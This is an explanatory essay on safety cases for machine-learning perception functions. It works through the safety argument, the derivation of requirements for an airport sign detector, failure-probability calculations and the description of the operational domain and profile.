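# Questions a safety case for a machine-learning function must answer: specification, operational profile, training data and adversarial examples

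## What a safety case for a machine-learning function has to show

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Standards and regulations require one in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control, and engineers also write them for railways, aircraft and defence equipment. No single test can settle whether a complex system is safe, so someone must explain why the tests, analyses and design measures together justify putting it into service, in a form that others can check.

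A safety case is harder to write when part of the system learns its behaviour from data. This part, called the machine-learning function, consists of a trained network (the model) and the processing before and after it. Its safety case must answer four questions. Is the requirement well defined? Do the training data represent the intended function? Has the developer dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model gets them wrong though a person would not? Does real operation match the assumptions made in training?

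The running example is a sign detector for taxiing aircraft, which *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) adapted from earlier work. A neural network processes images from a forward-facing camera to detect the "no entry" signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. A further step confirms a sign once the network has detected it in enough images of a short sequence. The system then alerts the crew, who remain the main safeguard against taxiing into a restricted area.

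### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is factual material, such as a test report, an analysis or the record of a review. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A claim without support is an assumption. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, so whoever writes the case breaks it into sub-claims until evidence can support or refute each one.

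For the sign detector, a small (invented) fragment might read:

- **Claim.** At the airports and in the weather for which the operator will use it, the detector misses signs no more often than its requirement allows.
- **Context.** The written requirement, and the list of airports, lighting and weather.
- **Argument.** A miss rate measured on test images carries over to operation if the test images resemble the ones the aircraft will meet.
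- **Sub-claim 1.** On images that the developers have never had, the miss rate is below the limit. Evidence: the test report.
- **Sub-claim 2.** Those images match operation, both in the conditions they show and in how often each condition occurs. Evidence: a comparison with recordings from taxiing aircraft.
- **Assumption.** The camera works and keeps its calibration.

Engineers usually draw such fragments as diagrams, mostly in one of two notations. One is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), for which the reference is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, the line of reasoning is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, context goes in a rounded rectangle, an assumption in an ellipse marked A, and a "solution" points to the evidence. An arrow with a solid head means "is supported by", and a hollow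 head means "in context of".

The other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), uses the three words as its node types. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, use a version that restricts each step of reasoning to one of five kinds:

1. decomposition, which splits a claim into parts;
2. substitution, which swaps a claim about one object for a claim about an equivalent object;
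3. concretion, which gives a loose term a precise definition;
4. calculation or proof;
5. evidence incorporation, where a document supports a claim directly.

Each step also has a side claim that justifies it. The fragment above is a substitution, with test images standing in for operational ones, and sub-claim 2 is its side claim. Sub-claim 2 is about the images rather than the detector, but the test report is worth little without it. Writing the side claim down matters more than the choice of notation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats GSN and the plainer claim diagrams as similar techniques with different symbols.

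A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim. Bloomfield and colleagues borrow a distinction from informal logic between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as the detector missing the same sign on every pass during trial runs at dusk. An undercutting defeater only removes the grounds for believing the claim. If the test images came from the same few airports as the training images, the detector may still be good, but the low miss rate is no longer evidence that it is. The safety case's author answers a defeater with further claims and evidence, or narrows the original claim until the doubt no longer applies. Often some doubt remains, and the author must then explain why it is tolerable.

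### A function specified by examples

In supervised learning, people label a collection of inputs with the correct outputs, and an algorithm fits a function to the pairs. For the sign detector the inputs are camera images and the labels record which signs each image contains. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, where they present a six-stage assurance method called AMLAS, write the training set as

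$$T = \{(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\}$$

and assume that some unknown function $y = f(x)$ generated every label. This $f$ is the target function. Training produces another function, $h$, meant to approximate it. (Pai uses different letters, $g$ for the target and $f$ for the learned function.) A loss function measures how far the outputs of $h$ lie from the labels, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters of $h$ to bring the loss down. What the developer wants, though, is generalisation, meaning correct outputs on images outside $T$. A single high-definition frame contains over six million numbers (1920 × 1080 pixels in three colours), so any training set, however large, covers almost none of the possible inputs.

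Ordinary software assurance starts from a written specification. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review that code, and measure how much of it the tests execute. Pai notes that aviation guidelines deliberately set no failure probabilities for software. Instead, they call for more rigorous development where a failure would be more severe, so that the process finds the errors. This approach assumes that someone can state the correct output for any input in terms a programmer can implement.

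Nobody can do that for the sign detector, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixel values make up a "no entry" sign. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) repeats an observation by Salay and Czarnecki that people often use machine learning because they cannot write a specification, and that ordinary code might have been enough if they could. The second difficulty the paper lists is that people cannot read the learned rule off the finished model. The network's behaviour is encoded in large matrices of numbers, and *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) points out that coding guidelines and code-coverage measurements are no use for assessing those. One image can exercise nearly every line of the program that runs a network, so full coverage is easy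 to reach and provides almost no evidence about how the network behaves.

According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a learning component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. On this view, a wrong label is a wrong requirement, a gap in the data is a missing requirement, and an accidental regularity is a requirement that nobody intended. The report cites a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. For inputs between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this assumption.

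The data are only partly the specification, because some requirements are still written down, such as the tolerable number of missed signs, the response time and the memory limit. Bloomfield and colleagues expect no new difficulty in expressing the last two. Conventional assurance also still applies to the computer and to the program that executes the network. An engineer can trace a requirement such as "detect the sign" to a broad set of training data, to a whole network and to test cases, but not to the particular weights that do the detecting. Tests can show that the function handles particular images correctly, but not that it meets the requirement in general, so the safety case depends on how well the tested images represent the rest.

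### Where the four questions come from

A network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same image, so if it misses a sign once, it will miss it again whenever it receives an identical image. This is called functional insufficiency, a source of hazard in which every component works as designed but the function is not good enough for the situation. Safety standards developed for hardware faults and programming errors cover it poorly.

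Burton and colleagues built their argument around it, for a camera system that detects objects in front of a self-driving car. Their top claim is that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in the detection function is acceptable; hardware faults and conventional design errors belong to a separate argument. The claim has meaning only against a stated requirement, for instance that the function shall locate persons from a given distance, with a given lateral accuracy and given rates of missed and phantom detections. It also rests on three assumptions:

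- **A1** concerns the operational profile, that is, which objects and conditions occur and how often.
- **A2** concerns the inputs, for example that the camera has enough resolution to show a person at 100 metres.
- **A3** is that the chosen kind of network could meet the requirement at all, given the right data and parameters.

The strategy is then to argue over causes. The authors collect the known reasons why a learned function might be insufficient and turn each into a sub-goal:

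- **G2.** The environment is well defined and the training data reflect it. Rare or dangerous situations are the usual gap, since they are hard to record.
- **G3.** The function withstands distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in operation and those in training. Vehicles and clothing change over the years, and drivers behave differently once automated cars are around them.
- **G4.** The function behaves uniformly over critical classes of situation. Adversarial examples come in here, mainly as a symptom that the network has attached importance to the wrong features.
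- **G5.** The function withstands differences between the platform that trained it and the one that runs it, such as a different image filter.
- **G6.** The function withstands changes to the system around it, such as a new lens or a camera mounted higher up.

The strength of an argument over causes depends on how complete the list of causes is, and the 2017 paper does not show that its list is complete. The paper offers the argument as an illustration and expects much of the evidence to need verification techniques that did not exist at the time. The assumptions deserve at least as much suspicion as the sub-goals. The argument depends heavily on A1 but takes it as given, and a reviewer today should expect to see A1 presented as a claim supported by evidence.

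Bloomfield and colleagues reason that a system is acceptably safe if it meets requirements that capture everything safety needs. They therefore ask whether the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Requirements are *well defined* if they meet the usual quality criteria, such as being unambiguous, consistent, verifiable, feasible and up to date. They are *complete* if they address every applicable safety issue, from deployment to disposal, and *valid* if meeting them would reduce the risk to a level that is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. All three conditions have to hold, because requirements can meet one without meeting the others. For example, a requirement to detect 90 per cent of signs in daylight might be well defined, but it does not cover night-time, and 90 per cent may be far too few.

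The paper applies the same template first to the system and then to the learned component, where it treats the training data as most of the functional requirements. For the component, "well defined" means that the labels are correct and consistent, and the paper adds a criterion that written requirements didn't need, that the data be representative. "Complete" means that the developers have traced every way the component can contribute to a hazard and addressed each one, in the data or elsewhere. "Valid" means that the performance thresholds translate into risk, which the paper acknowledges is hard. Experts tested the template in workshops by proposing defeaters, including that nobody can identify all hazardous events and that the numerical requirements may be wrong. The template had not yet been applied to a specific vehicle when the paper was published.

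| Question | Burton and colleagues | Bloomfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Is the requirement well defined? | Stated requirement as context; first half of G2; A3 | Well defined, complete and valid, at system level |
| Do the training data stand for the intended function? | Second half of G2 | Well defined (with "representative" added) and complete, at component level |
| Are adversarial examples dealt with? | G4 | No branch of its own; touched on under "verifiable" |
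| Does operation match what training assumed? | G3, G5, G6; A1, A2 | "Up to date"; validity of assumptions about people's behaviour |

One team started from causes of error and the other from qualities of requirements, but both came to ask about the data and the operating context. That is some reason to think these questions are the right ones. The teams differ in how much attention they give adversarial examples, which get a sub-goal in 2017 and hardly more than a paragraph in 2021.

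### Why the model cannot be safe on its own

None of the four questions can be answered for a model by itself. Paterson and colleagues separate safety from performance and reliability because a safety claim refers to the system around the model, the model's role in it, the environment and the hazards present. An accurate model can still be dangerous. Smith and colleagues describe a lane-keeping function whose training data left out roadworks. It correctly locates the old, removed lane markings and accurately estimates the distance to them, and the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. An inaccurate output can also be safe if the system tolerates the error.

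If the sign detector misses a sign in one image, no harm is done as long as the network finds it in enough of the neighbouring images, and if the whole function misses the sign, no harm is done as long as the pilot sees it. If the same network were used in an aircraft that relies on automatic braking, with nobody watching, its accuracy would be unchanged but the old safety case would no longer apply. What counts as a failure also depends on where the function's boundary is drawn. In the earlier version of the design, the confirmation step belonged to the braking controller, and the learned component was the network alone. Pai moved confirmation inside the component. An engineer therefore has to define the boundary before quoting any failure rate.

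This dependence on the system also sets the order of the work. The engineer starts from a hazard and derives a requirement that tests of the model can confirm or refute, then describes where and how often the function will be used, since training data and test results can be judged only against that description. The engineer next examines the training data, works out how much testing is needed to support a claimed failure rate, considers adversarial examples, and sets up checks that conditions in operation still match those in training. Only after these steps can the engineer assemble the argument for a reviewer and for regulators, whose demands differ between cars, aircraft and medical devices. Functions built on large pretrained models come last because their developers may never have seen most of the training data, and the earlier steps depend on having seen it.

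## Turning a hazard into a requirement the model can be tested against

The sign detector exists to prevent two kinds of accident. An aircraft might taxi into a prohibited area, such as a taxiway meant for traffic in the other direction, or it might leave the airfield surface for a road that crosses it. Engineers can't test a neural network against either accident directly, because the network only produces detections, one image at a time. They have to work out how many detections it may get wrong before an accident becomes too likely. Pai derives this limit for the sign detector.

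### From the hazard to a limit for the function

The first step is to rate how serious a failure of the alert would be. The safety assessment rates it as "minor" because the pilots are also looking out for signs. Under US aviation guidance, a minor failure may occur up to 10⁻³ times per flight hour. Without the pilots as a safeguard, every limit below would be stricter.

The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and assigns each point a share of the allowed probability. Pai corrects the tree from the earlier version of the design, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting system. An alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is running normally, because the network did not recognise the sign. The corrected tree defines a malfunction of the alert as either an alert when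 no sign is present or no alert when one is.

The tree's budget for signs the learned component fails to confirm is 4×10⁻⁴ per flight. The assessment assumes two signs per flight and halves the budget, so the component's probability of missing a sign must be below 2×10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000, per taxi operation.

Engineers do not normally put an event like this in a fault tree, which by convention holds hardware failures with known rates. It may also seem odd to give a deterministic network a failure probability at all. Pai justifies it by defining the probability over the inputs:

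$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network gets image $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\Pr_X(x)$ is how often that image occurs in operation. The network's output for each image is fixed, so the only randomness is in which images it receives. The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and the operational profile, and it changes if the same network is used at a foggier airport.

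### From the function to a single image

The function must find a sign within 12 images. This limit follows from the aircraft's top taxiing speed (30 knots, or 15.43 m/s), its maximum deceleration (6 m/s²), the pilot's reaction time (3 s) and the distance at which detection must start (85 m). Pai takes the result from the earlier design without repeating the derivation, but we can roughly reconstruct it. The aircraft covers 46 m while the pilot reacts and 20 m while it brakes, which leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Twelve images in 1.2 seconds is about ten images a second.

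The function confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. Let $p$ be the miss probability, the chance that the network misses the sign in one image that contains it. If $p$ is the same for every image, and a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

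$$\Pr(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The factor $\binom{12}{i}$ counts the ways of choosing which $i$ images the network misses. For $p = 0.1$ the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7×10⁻⁵, and the other five bring the total to 5.0×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The total rises steeply with $p$, reaching the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ at about $p = 0.124$ and 3.9×10⁻³ at $p = 0.2$, almost 80 times its value at $p = 0.1$.

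So 0.124 is the most that the objective allows, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. The two figures play different parts. The 0.124 is a ceiling on the generalisation error, the network's expected error on inputs drawn from the operational profile. If one scores each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, the expected score is just the probability of a wrong answer, so for images that contain a sign the generalisation error and the miss probability are the same thing. Nobody can measure it exactly, because nobody has all the images that the aircraft will ever meet. The 0.1 is a limit on the miss rate in a test, and the gap between the two leaves room for a test result that flatters the network. (Pai also derives from this gap how many independent test images a developer needs.)

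The designer can choose the confirmation threshold. Requiring 7 detections out of 12 would lower the ceiling on $p$ to about 0.083, and requiring only 5 would raise it to about 0.17. (These values are recalculated; Pai reads slightly higher ones off a graph.) A lower threshold allows the network to miss more detections but lets more false alerts through. The choice of formula also matters. The earlier design used the Poisson distribution and arrived at a miss probability of 0.19 with a threshold of 5. In the binomial formula, those values give a failure probability of about 4×10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

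### When the images are not independent

The 12 images show the same sign, through the same lens, within about a second. If low sun or dirt on the sign makes the network miss it in one image, the network will probably miss it in the next, and the binomial formula does not account for this.

A simple way to see how much it matters is to give each approach to a sign its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and to treat the images as independent within that approach. The number of misses $M$ then follows a beta-binomial distribution:

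$$\Pr(M = k) = \binom{12}{k}\,\frac{B(k+\alpha,\; 12-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The average miss probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the correlation between misses in any two images of the same approach is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. With α = 0.9 and β = 8.1, both equal 0.1. The table keeps the average miss probability at 0.1 throughout and changes only the correlation. These are new calculations, not Pai's.

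| Correlation between misses | Chance of missing a second image, given one miss | Probability of not confirming the sign | Compared with the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 5.0×10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 1.8×10⁻⁴ | nine tenths |
| 0.1 | 19% | 8.1×10⁻³ | about 40 times |
| 0.5 | 55% | 7.3×10⁻² | about 360 times |
| 1 (full dependence) | 100% | 0.1 | 500 times |

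A correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly all the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. A correlation of 0.1 still sounds weak, but it makes the function miss about one sign in 120, compared with one in 20,000 if misses were independent. A per-image test would give the same result in both cases. In this model, about one approach in twenty has a miss probability above 0.3, and those approaches account for most of the failures. With full dependence, 12 images are no better than one.

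At a correlation of 0.1, the developer would have to reduce the average miss probability from 0.1 to just under 0.009 to get back under the limit. Alternatively, the function could confirm a sign on 2 detections out of 12, which would cause more false alerts. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a developer has to estimate the real value from recorded approaches. The beta-binomial model is also crude, since it assumes the first and last images are as strongly correlated as two neighbouring ones.

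Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and that the independence condition is not met, but states that the binomial model is used only to define the requirements. To verify the component, the developer must test it on realistic, correlated data against all of the requirements, including the overall limit of 2×10⁻⁴.

This is a good defence of the requirements taken together, because a team that runs the complete function on real sequences and shows that it misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 has met the safety objective, however the misses cluster. It is a weaker defence of the 0.1 figure. Pai argues that the requirements meet the objective "by construction", because random behaviour lies between a perfect network and one that always fails, and is therefore a tolerable worst case. But a network whose misses cluster also lies between those extremes and does worse than the random one,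 so meeting the per-image limit is not enough. Strictly, it isn't necessary either, since a network that missed exactly 6 images in every 12 would have a miss rate of 0.5 and the function would never fail.

The per-image limit of 0.1 is best used as a development target, to quickly reject networks that are clearly too weak. If a safety case offers only a per-image miss rate as evidence, the reviewer should ask for results per approach. Those require far more data, because 12 images of one sign count as a single trial, and checking a limit of one in 5,000 takes many thousands of trials.

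### Three stop-sign requirements and one score

Paterson and colleagues go through a similar derivation for a car that must obey stop signs. They begin with the number of signs that a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles and the number of signs the car would pass in that distance. Together these give a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the car's decision logic then determine how many frames must contain a detection, and the car's speed and braking determine how far away detection must start. The result is three requirements for the object detector:

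- It shall detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 m.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign where there is none shall be below 1% in each frame.
- It shall place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

The team then replaces all three with one requirement for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A companion requirement extends this to stated ranges of rain, fog and glare. Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors. A detector gives each detection a confidence value, and the developer sets the minimum value the system accepts. Lowering this threshold raises *recall*, the share of real signs that the detector finds, but usually reduces *precision*, the share of its detections that are real. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the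 threshold varies, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas across object types. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough.

A detector that misses too many signs can have the same average precision as one that misses none. Suppose one detector never reports a false sign but misses 10% of real signs at every confidence threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, although the safety requirement permits it to miss only 5%. A second detector that finds every sign, but makes one false detection in every ten at every threshold, also has an average precision of 0.90.

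The score also depends on how common signs are in the test data. A detector might find the sign in 95% of the frames that contain one and report a false sign in 1% of the frames that do not. If half the test frames contain a sign, 99% of its detections are correct. If one frame in 200 contains a sign, which is closer to a real drive, only 32% of its detections are correct, even though the detector and the probabilities in the safety requirements are the same.

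Position is harder still, because the score measures the overlap between boxes in an image, while the safety requirement is in metres on the road. For a sign 0.75 m wide, a sideways error of 1.2 m leaves no overlap, but an error of 1.2 m in distance may leave the overlap unchanged, because a box drawn on an image has no depth. Paterson and colleagues propose to justify the overlap threshold by showing that any overlap below it means a position error of more than 1.2 m. The safety case needs the converse, that any error of more than 1.2 m puts the overlap below the threshold, because otherwise a detector can pass while putting signs in the wrong place.

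The paper itself warns that a single value can rarely serve as a safety threshold, and it lists the choice of precise metrics among its open questions. To choose among candidate models, it goes back to comparing misses with false detections, which is generally the safer practice. The separate limits should stay as the requirements, and the combined score can help rank candidates during development.

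Even a separate limit can look stricter than it is. At 25 frames a second (an assumed rate), a 1% chance of a false detection per frame means one every four seconds on average, or 900 an hour. A car that braked for each of them would be undriveable, so the limit only makes sense alongside a rule for confirming detections. If the errors are independent, the aircraft's rule of 6 in 12 removes practically all of them, since the chance of a false confirmation in any given set of 12 frames is about 9×10⁻¹⁰. But false detections also cluster. The paper mentions that a detector might take trees and advertising boards for stop signs. Six such boards an hour, each misread for the six seconds it is in view, would also produce 900 false frames, but the rule would confirm all six and the car would stop for each.

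### Assumptions and guarantees

All of these requirements hold only under certain conditions. The usual way to make the conditions explicit is to write the requirement as a contract, as Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, does:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

The requirement is that, for every input $i$, if the assumptions $A$ hold, then the output $M(i)$ of the learned function satisfies the guarantee $G$. No realistic perception function can meet this for every input, so the practical requirement is $\Pr(G \mid A) \geq AC$, where $AC$ is the acceptance criterion and the probability is weighted by how often each input occurs in operation. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly, so any measured failure rate only approximates the real one, as Burton points out.

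For the sign detector, a contract with Pai's figures might read as follows.

*Assumptions.* The camera is working, calibrated and firmly mounted. Images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order, and pre-processing adds nothing misleading. Nothing else in the scene could pass for a "no entry" sign. The aircraft taxis at 30 knots or less, and the sign is visible from 85 m.

*Guarantee.* On at least 99.98% of approaches, the network detects the sign in 6 or more of the 12 images.

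The input $i$ here has to be a sequence of 12 images, because the contract cannot express the guarantee over a single image. Besides average error rates, Burton allows a guarantee to limit the number of successive errors or require that errors be spread evenly over different classes of input. A guarantee can also require the detector's confidence values to match its accuracy, so that about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Burton gives "Detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a requirement that is not yet usable. Someone still has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the function must detect, and how many misclassifications in a row the car can tolerate.

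Under the contract, the implication is true whenever an assumption is false, whatever the function does, so a developer can make any detector compliant by adding assumptions, without making the aircraft safer. If some assumption fails on one approach in a thousand, and the function then misses the sign, those approaches alone produce five times the permitted failures. Each assumption therefore needs someone responsible for it and an argument that it is true and stays true in operation. Burton requires this argument but leaves it for separate treatment. A maintenance team can check the camera mount, and the aircraft can measure its own speed. The assumption that nothing in the scene resembles a "no entry" sign is different because checking it means telling signs from non-signs, which is the network's job.

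### The specification paradox

That assumption is one case of a more general difficulty. Nobody can write down how to recognise a sign, yet the safety case has to state when the recognition is safe. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, calls this the "specification paradox" and asks how anyone can define the conditions under which a function is safe if its behaviour could not be specified. Burton also asks what follows from using data from the same distribution to define those conditions.

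Part of the answer is that judging a result is easier than giving a rule for producing it. A surveyed map of the airport shows where every sign stands, so a tester can use it to mark each recorded approach as a success or a failure. The guarantee can then be stated in terms of physical signs, without mentioning pixels, as all of the figures in Pai's derivation are.

The conditions are harder to specify because people describe them in words such as rain, glare and distance, while a network may fail on some combination of texture and contrast that has no name. A list that seems complete to people can therefore omit the condition that causes a failure. The data Burton asks about make this worse, because test images from the same collection as the training images have the same gaps. If neither set includes a sign half covered by snow, the test cannot reveal that the network has never learned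 to handle one.

Burton suggests reducing the problem by simplifying the task, for instance by requiring a car to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that nobody has to define a pedestrian. Another way is to restrict where and when the function operates. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) proposes refining the specification continuously alongside development, because failures of a trained network often show which conditions the requirement left out. This is sensible, but data that have helped to rewrite the requirement can no longer serve as an independent check on it. None of these measures removes the paradox, and whoever signs the safety case accepts that there are some conditions nobody has thought of.

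### Signs of a badly defined requirement

Requirements for learned functions can have the usual faults of written requirements, such as vagueness and omission. They also go wrong in ways that are easy to overlook because a number makes them look precise.

- *The unit is unclear.* Pai's limit of 2×10⁻⁴ comes from halving a figure per flight because there are two signs per flight, which makes it a limit per sign. The written requirement has it per taxi operation. If a taxi operation passes two signs, the two readings differ by a factor of two.
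- *A dangerous function would pass on one reading.* "In 95% of frames" could mean 95% of the frames for each stop sign, or 95% of all frames pooled together. On the pooled reading, a detector that never sees one sign in twenty complies.
- *Only one kind of error has a limit.* A function that raised an alert all the time would meet every limit on missed signs. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.
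- *It conflicts with another requirement.* Pai also limits the proportion of misses per set of 12 images to 0.187, which is the expected proportion plus one standard deviation. If this applies to every set, 3 misses break it, and a network that meets the 0.1 limit with independent errors will have 3 or more in about one set in nine. If it applies to the average, it is looser than the 0.1 limit and adds nothing.
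- *Nobody can explain the number.* A threshold should trace back to a hazard. If it appeared only after the test results did, it may simply describe what the network achieved. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a team may revise a requirement when the network performs differently from what it expected, but the team then has to work out what the change does to the risk of the whole system.
- *Testers cannot turn it into test cases.* Two people who apply the requirement to the same recording should agree on whether the function passed. If they argue about whether a sign half hidden behind a fuel truck counts, the requirement needs rewriting before anyone collects more data.

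## Describing where and how often the function will be used

The sign detector may miss the sign in at most 10% of test images, but this limit means little until someone has decided which images belong in the test. That decision requires an operational design domain and an operational profile. The operational design domain lists the conditions in which the function should work, such as the airports, the taxiing speed, the type of camera and the weather, for example rain of up to 4 mm an hour. The operational profile gives the probability of each condition in real use, for example one approach in five.

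The domain alone is not enough to estimate a failure rate. If the detector works well in sunshine and badly in rain, its overall miss rate depends on how often it rains, and the domain only establishes that it may rain. The domain is still needed because a profile alone gives a rate but no limits on use, so the crew would not know whether they can still rely on the alert when it starts to snow.

The terms vary between industries. Car makers use "operational design domain" for the conditions of the whole vehicle. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" for those of the learned component. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) includes the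 distribution of a parameter, where relevant, in the domain description. Keeping the domain and the profile separate makes a missing profile easier to notice.

### Weighting failures by use

The operational profile comes from the reliability engineering of ordinary software. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) defined it as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and used it to direct testing towards the most-used operations. Musa's (1999) slides give the example of a telephone service in which voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations when answered and 17% when unanswered, fax calls make up 15%, and other operations make up the rest.

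A telephone service has a countable list of operations and can log each one, but a sign detector receives images that are almost never identical. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which bases a reliability model on the operational profile, therefore treats the profile as a distribution over the whole input space. Dong, Huang and colleagues knew of only two recent studies that had explicitly used a profile to test learned components.

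Pai's failure probability adds up the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong. Nobody can list those images, so the engineer sorts the images that contain a sign into groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$, which do not overlap and together cover the domain. Collecting the terms of the sum group by group gives

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,p_j$$

$$w_j = \sum_{x \in G_j} \Pr\nolimits_X(x), \qquad p_j = \frac{1}{w_j}\sum_{x \in G_j} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

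Here $w_j$ is the share of operation that falls into group $j$, and $p_j$ is the miss rate within that group. The $w_j$ come from the operational profile and the $p_j$ from tests.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the detector misses the sign in 2% of images in clear daylight, 8% on clear nights and 40% in rain.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of test images | Contribution | Share in service | Contribution |
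|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Clear night | 8% | 15% | 1.2% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Rain | 40% | 5% | 2.0% | 20% | 8.0% |
| All | | 100% | **4.8%** | 100% | **11.4%** |

The network misses 4.8% in testing, which meets the 10% limit, but 11.4% in service, which exceeds it. The error comes entirely from how much weight the test average gives each operating condition. A developer can collect far more rain images than the profile calls for, as long as someone reweights the results to match the profile before quoting an average.

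The function exceeds its limit of one missed sign in 5,000, even though its miss rate of 11.4% per image is below the 12.4% that the limit would allow if images were independent. They are not independent, because all 12 images of an approach share the same weather. Even if misses are independent within each kind of weather, the function fails to confirm the sign on 16% of rainy approaches. With rain on one approach in five, it misses about one sign in 32. In the test mix, the miss rate is only 4.8% per image, but rain on 5% of approaches is enough for the function to miss signs at 40 times the allowed rate. To meet the limit with the service profile, the developer would have to reduce the miss rate in rain from 40% to just under 16%.

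### Choosing parameters and ranges

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into environmental ones, such as rain and brightness; operational ones, such as speed and altitude; and those of system health, such as whether the function must cope with a worn or failed sensor. Part of a description for the sign detector might look like this (again invented):

| Parameter | Included | How often | Source |
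|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | The operator's twelve airports | 31% of approaches at the main base, 2–11% at each of the others | Flight schedule |
| Light and weather | Clear daylight, clear night, rain up to 4 mm/h | 50%, 30%, 20% | Airport weather reports, matched to taxi times |
| Taxiing speed | Up to 30 knots | 90% of approaches below 20 knots | Flight recorders |
| Dirt on the lens | Up to 2% of the image | Some dirt on 7% of approaches | Sample of recorded images |
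| Blur from vibration | Up to 3 pixels | Median 0.8 pixels | Sample of recorded images |

Someone describing an airport would be unlikely to think of the last two rows. EASA notes that the component needs parameters missing from the system description, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration for a camera. Pai goes further and wants both the domain and the distribution to include abnormal and limiting inputs, arguing that a network's fragility under disturbance usually means these two were inadequately defined.

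*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for building such a table. The engineer first describes who will use the system and how, including scenarios in which it is outside its limits. The engineer then uses these descriptions to derive the domain of the whole system, under the headings of scenery (whatever stays in place), environment and dynamic elements (whatever moves, including the aircraft itself). Each row has a value, a unit and the word "include" or "exclude". Next, the engineer breaks the system down into functions and identifies which ones are learned.

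For each learned function, the engineer keeps the rows that affect it and translates them into properties of its input. For the sign detector, distance becomes size in the image. With a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels across, a sign one metre wide and 85 m away is about 20 pixels wide. The engineer then adds the properties of the sensor and looks for anything else that could alter the signal, by following its path from the scene to the model and by searching standards and existing data sets. Two further columns list each parameter's distribution and the sensor that supplies it. Independent experts then check the table for errors and omissions.

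Werner and colleagues applied the procedure to an experimental collision-avoidance system whose neural networks compress large tables of advice for pilots. By their count, the description of the horizontal component has 16 attributes, compared with six in an earlier description of the same task. The earlier description did not restrict the type of aircraft, so helicopter data could have entered the data set unnoticed. It also omitted how fast the aircraft can turn, which affects the best advice.

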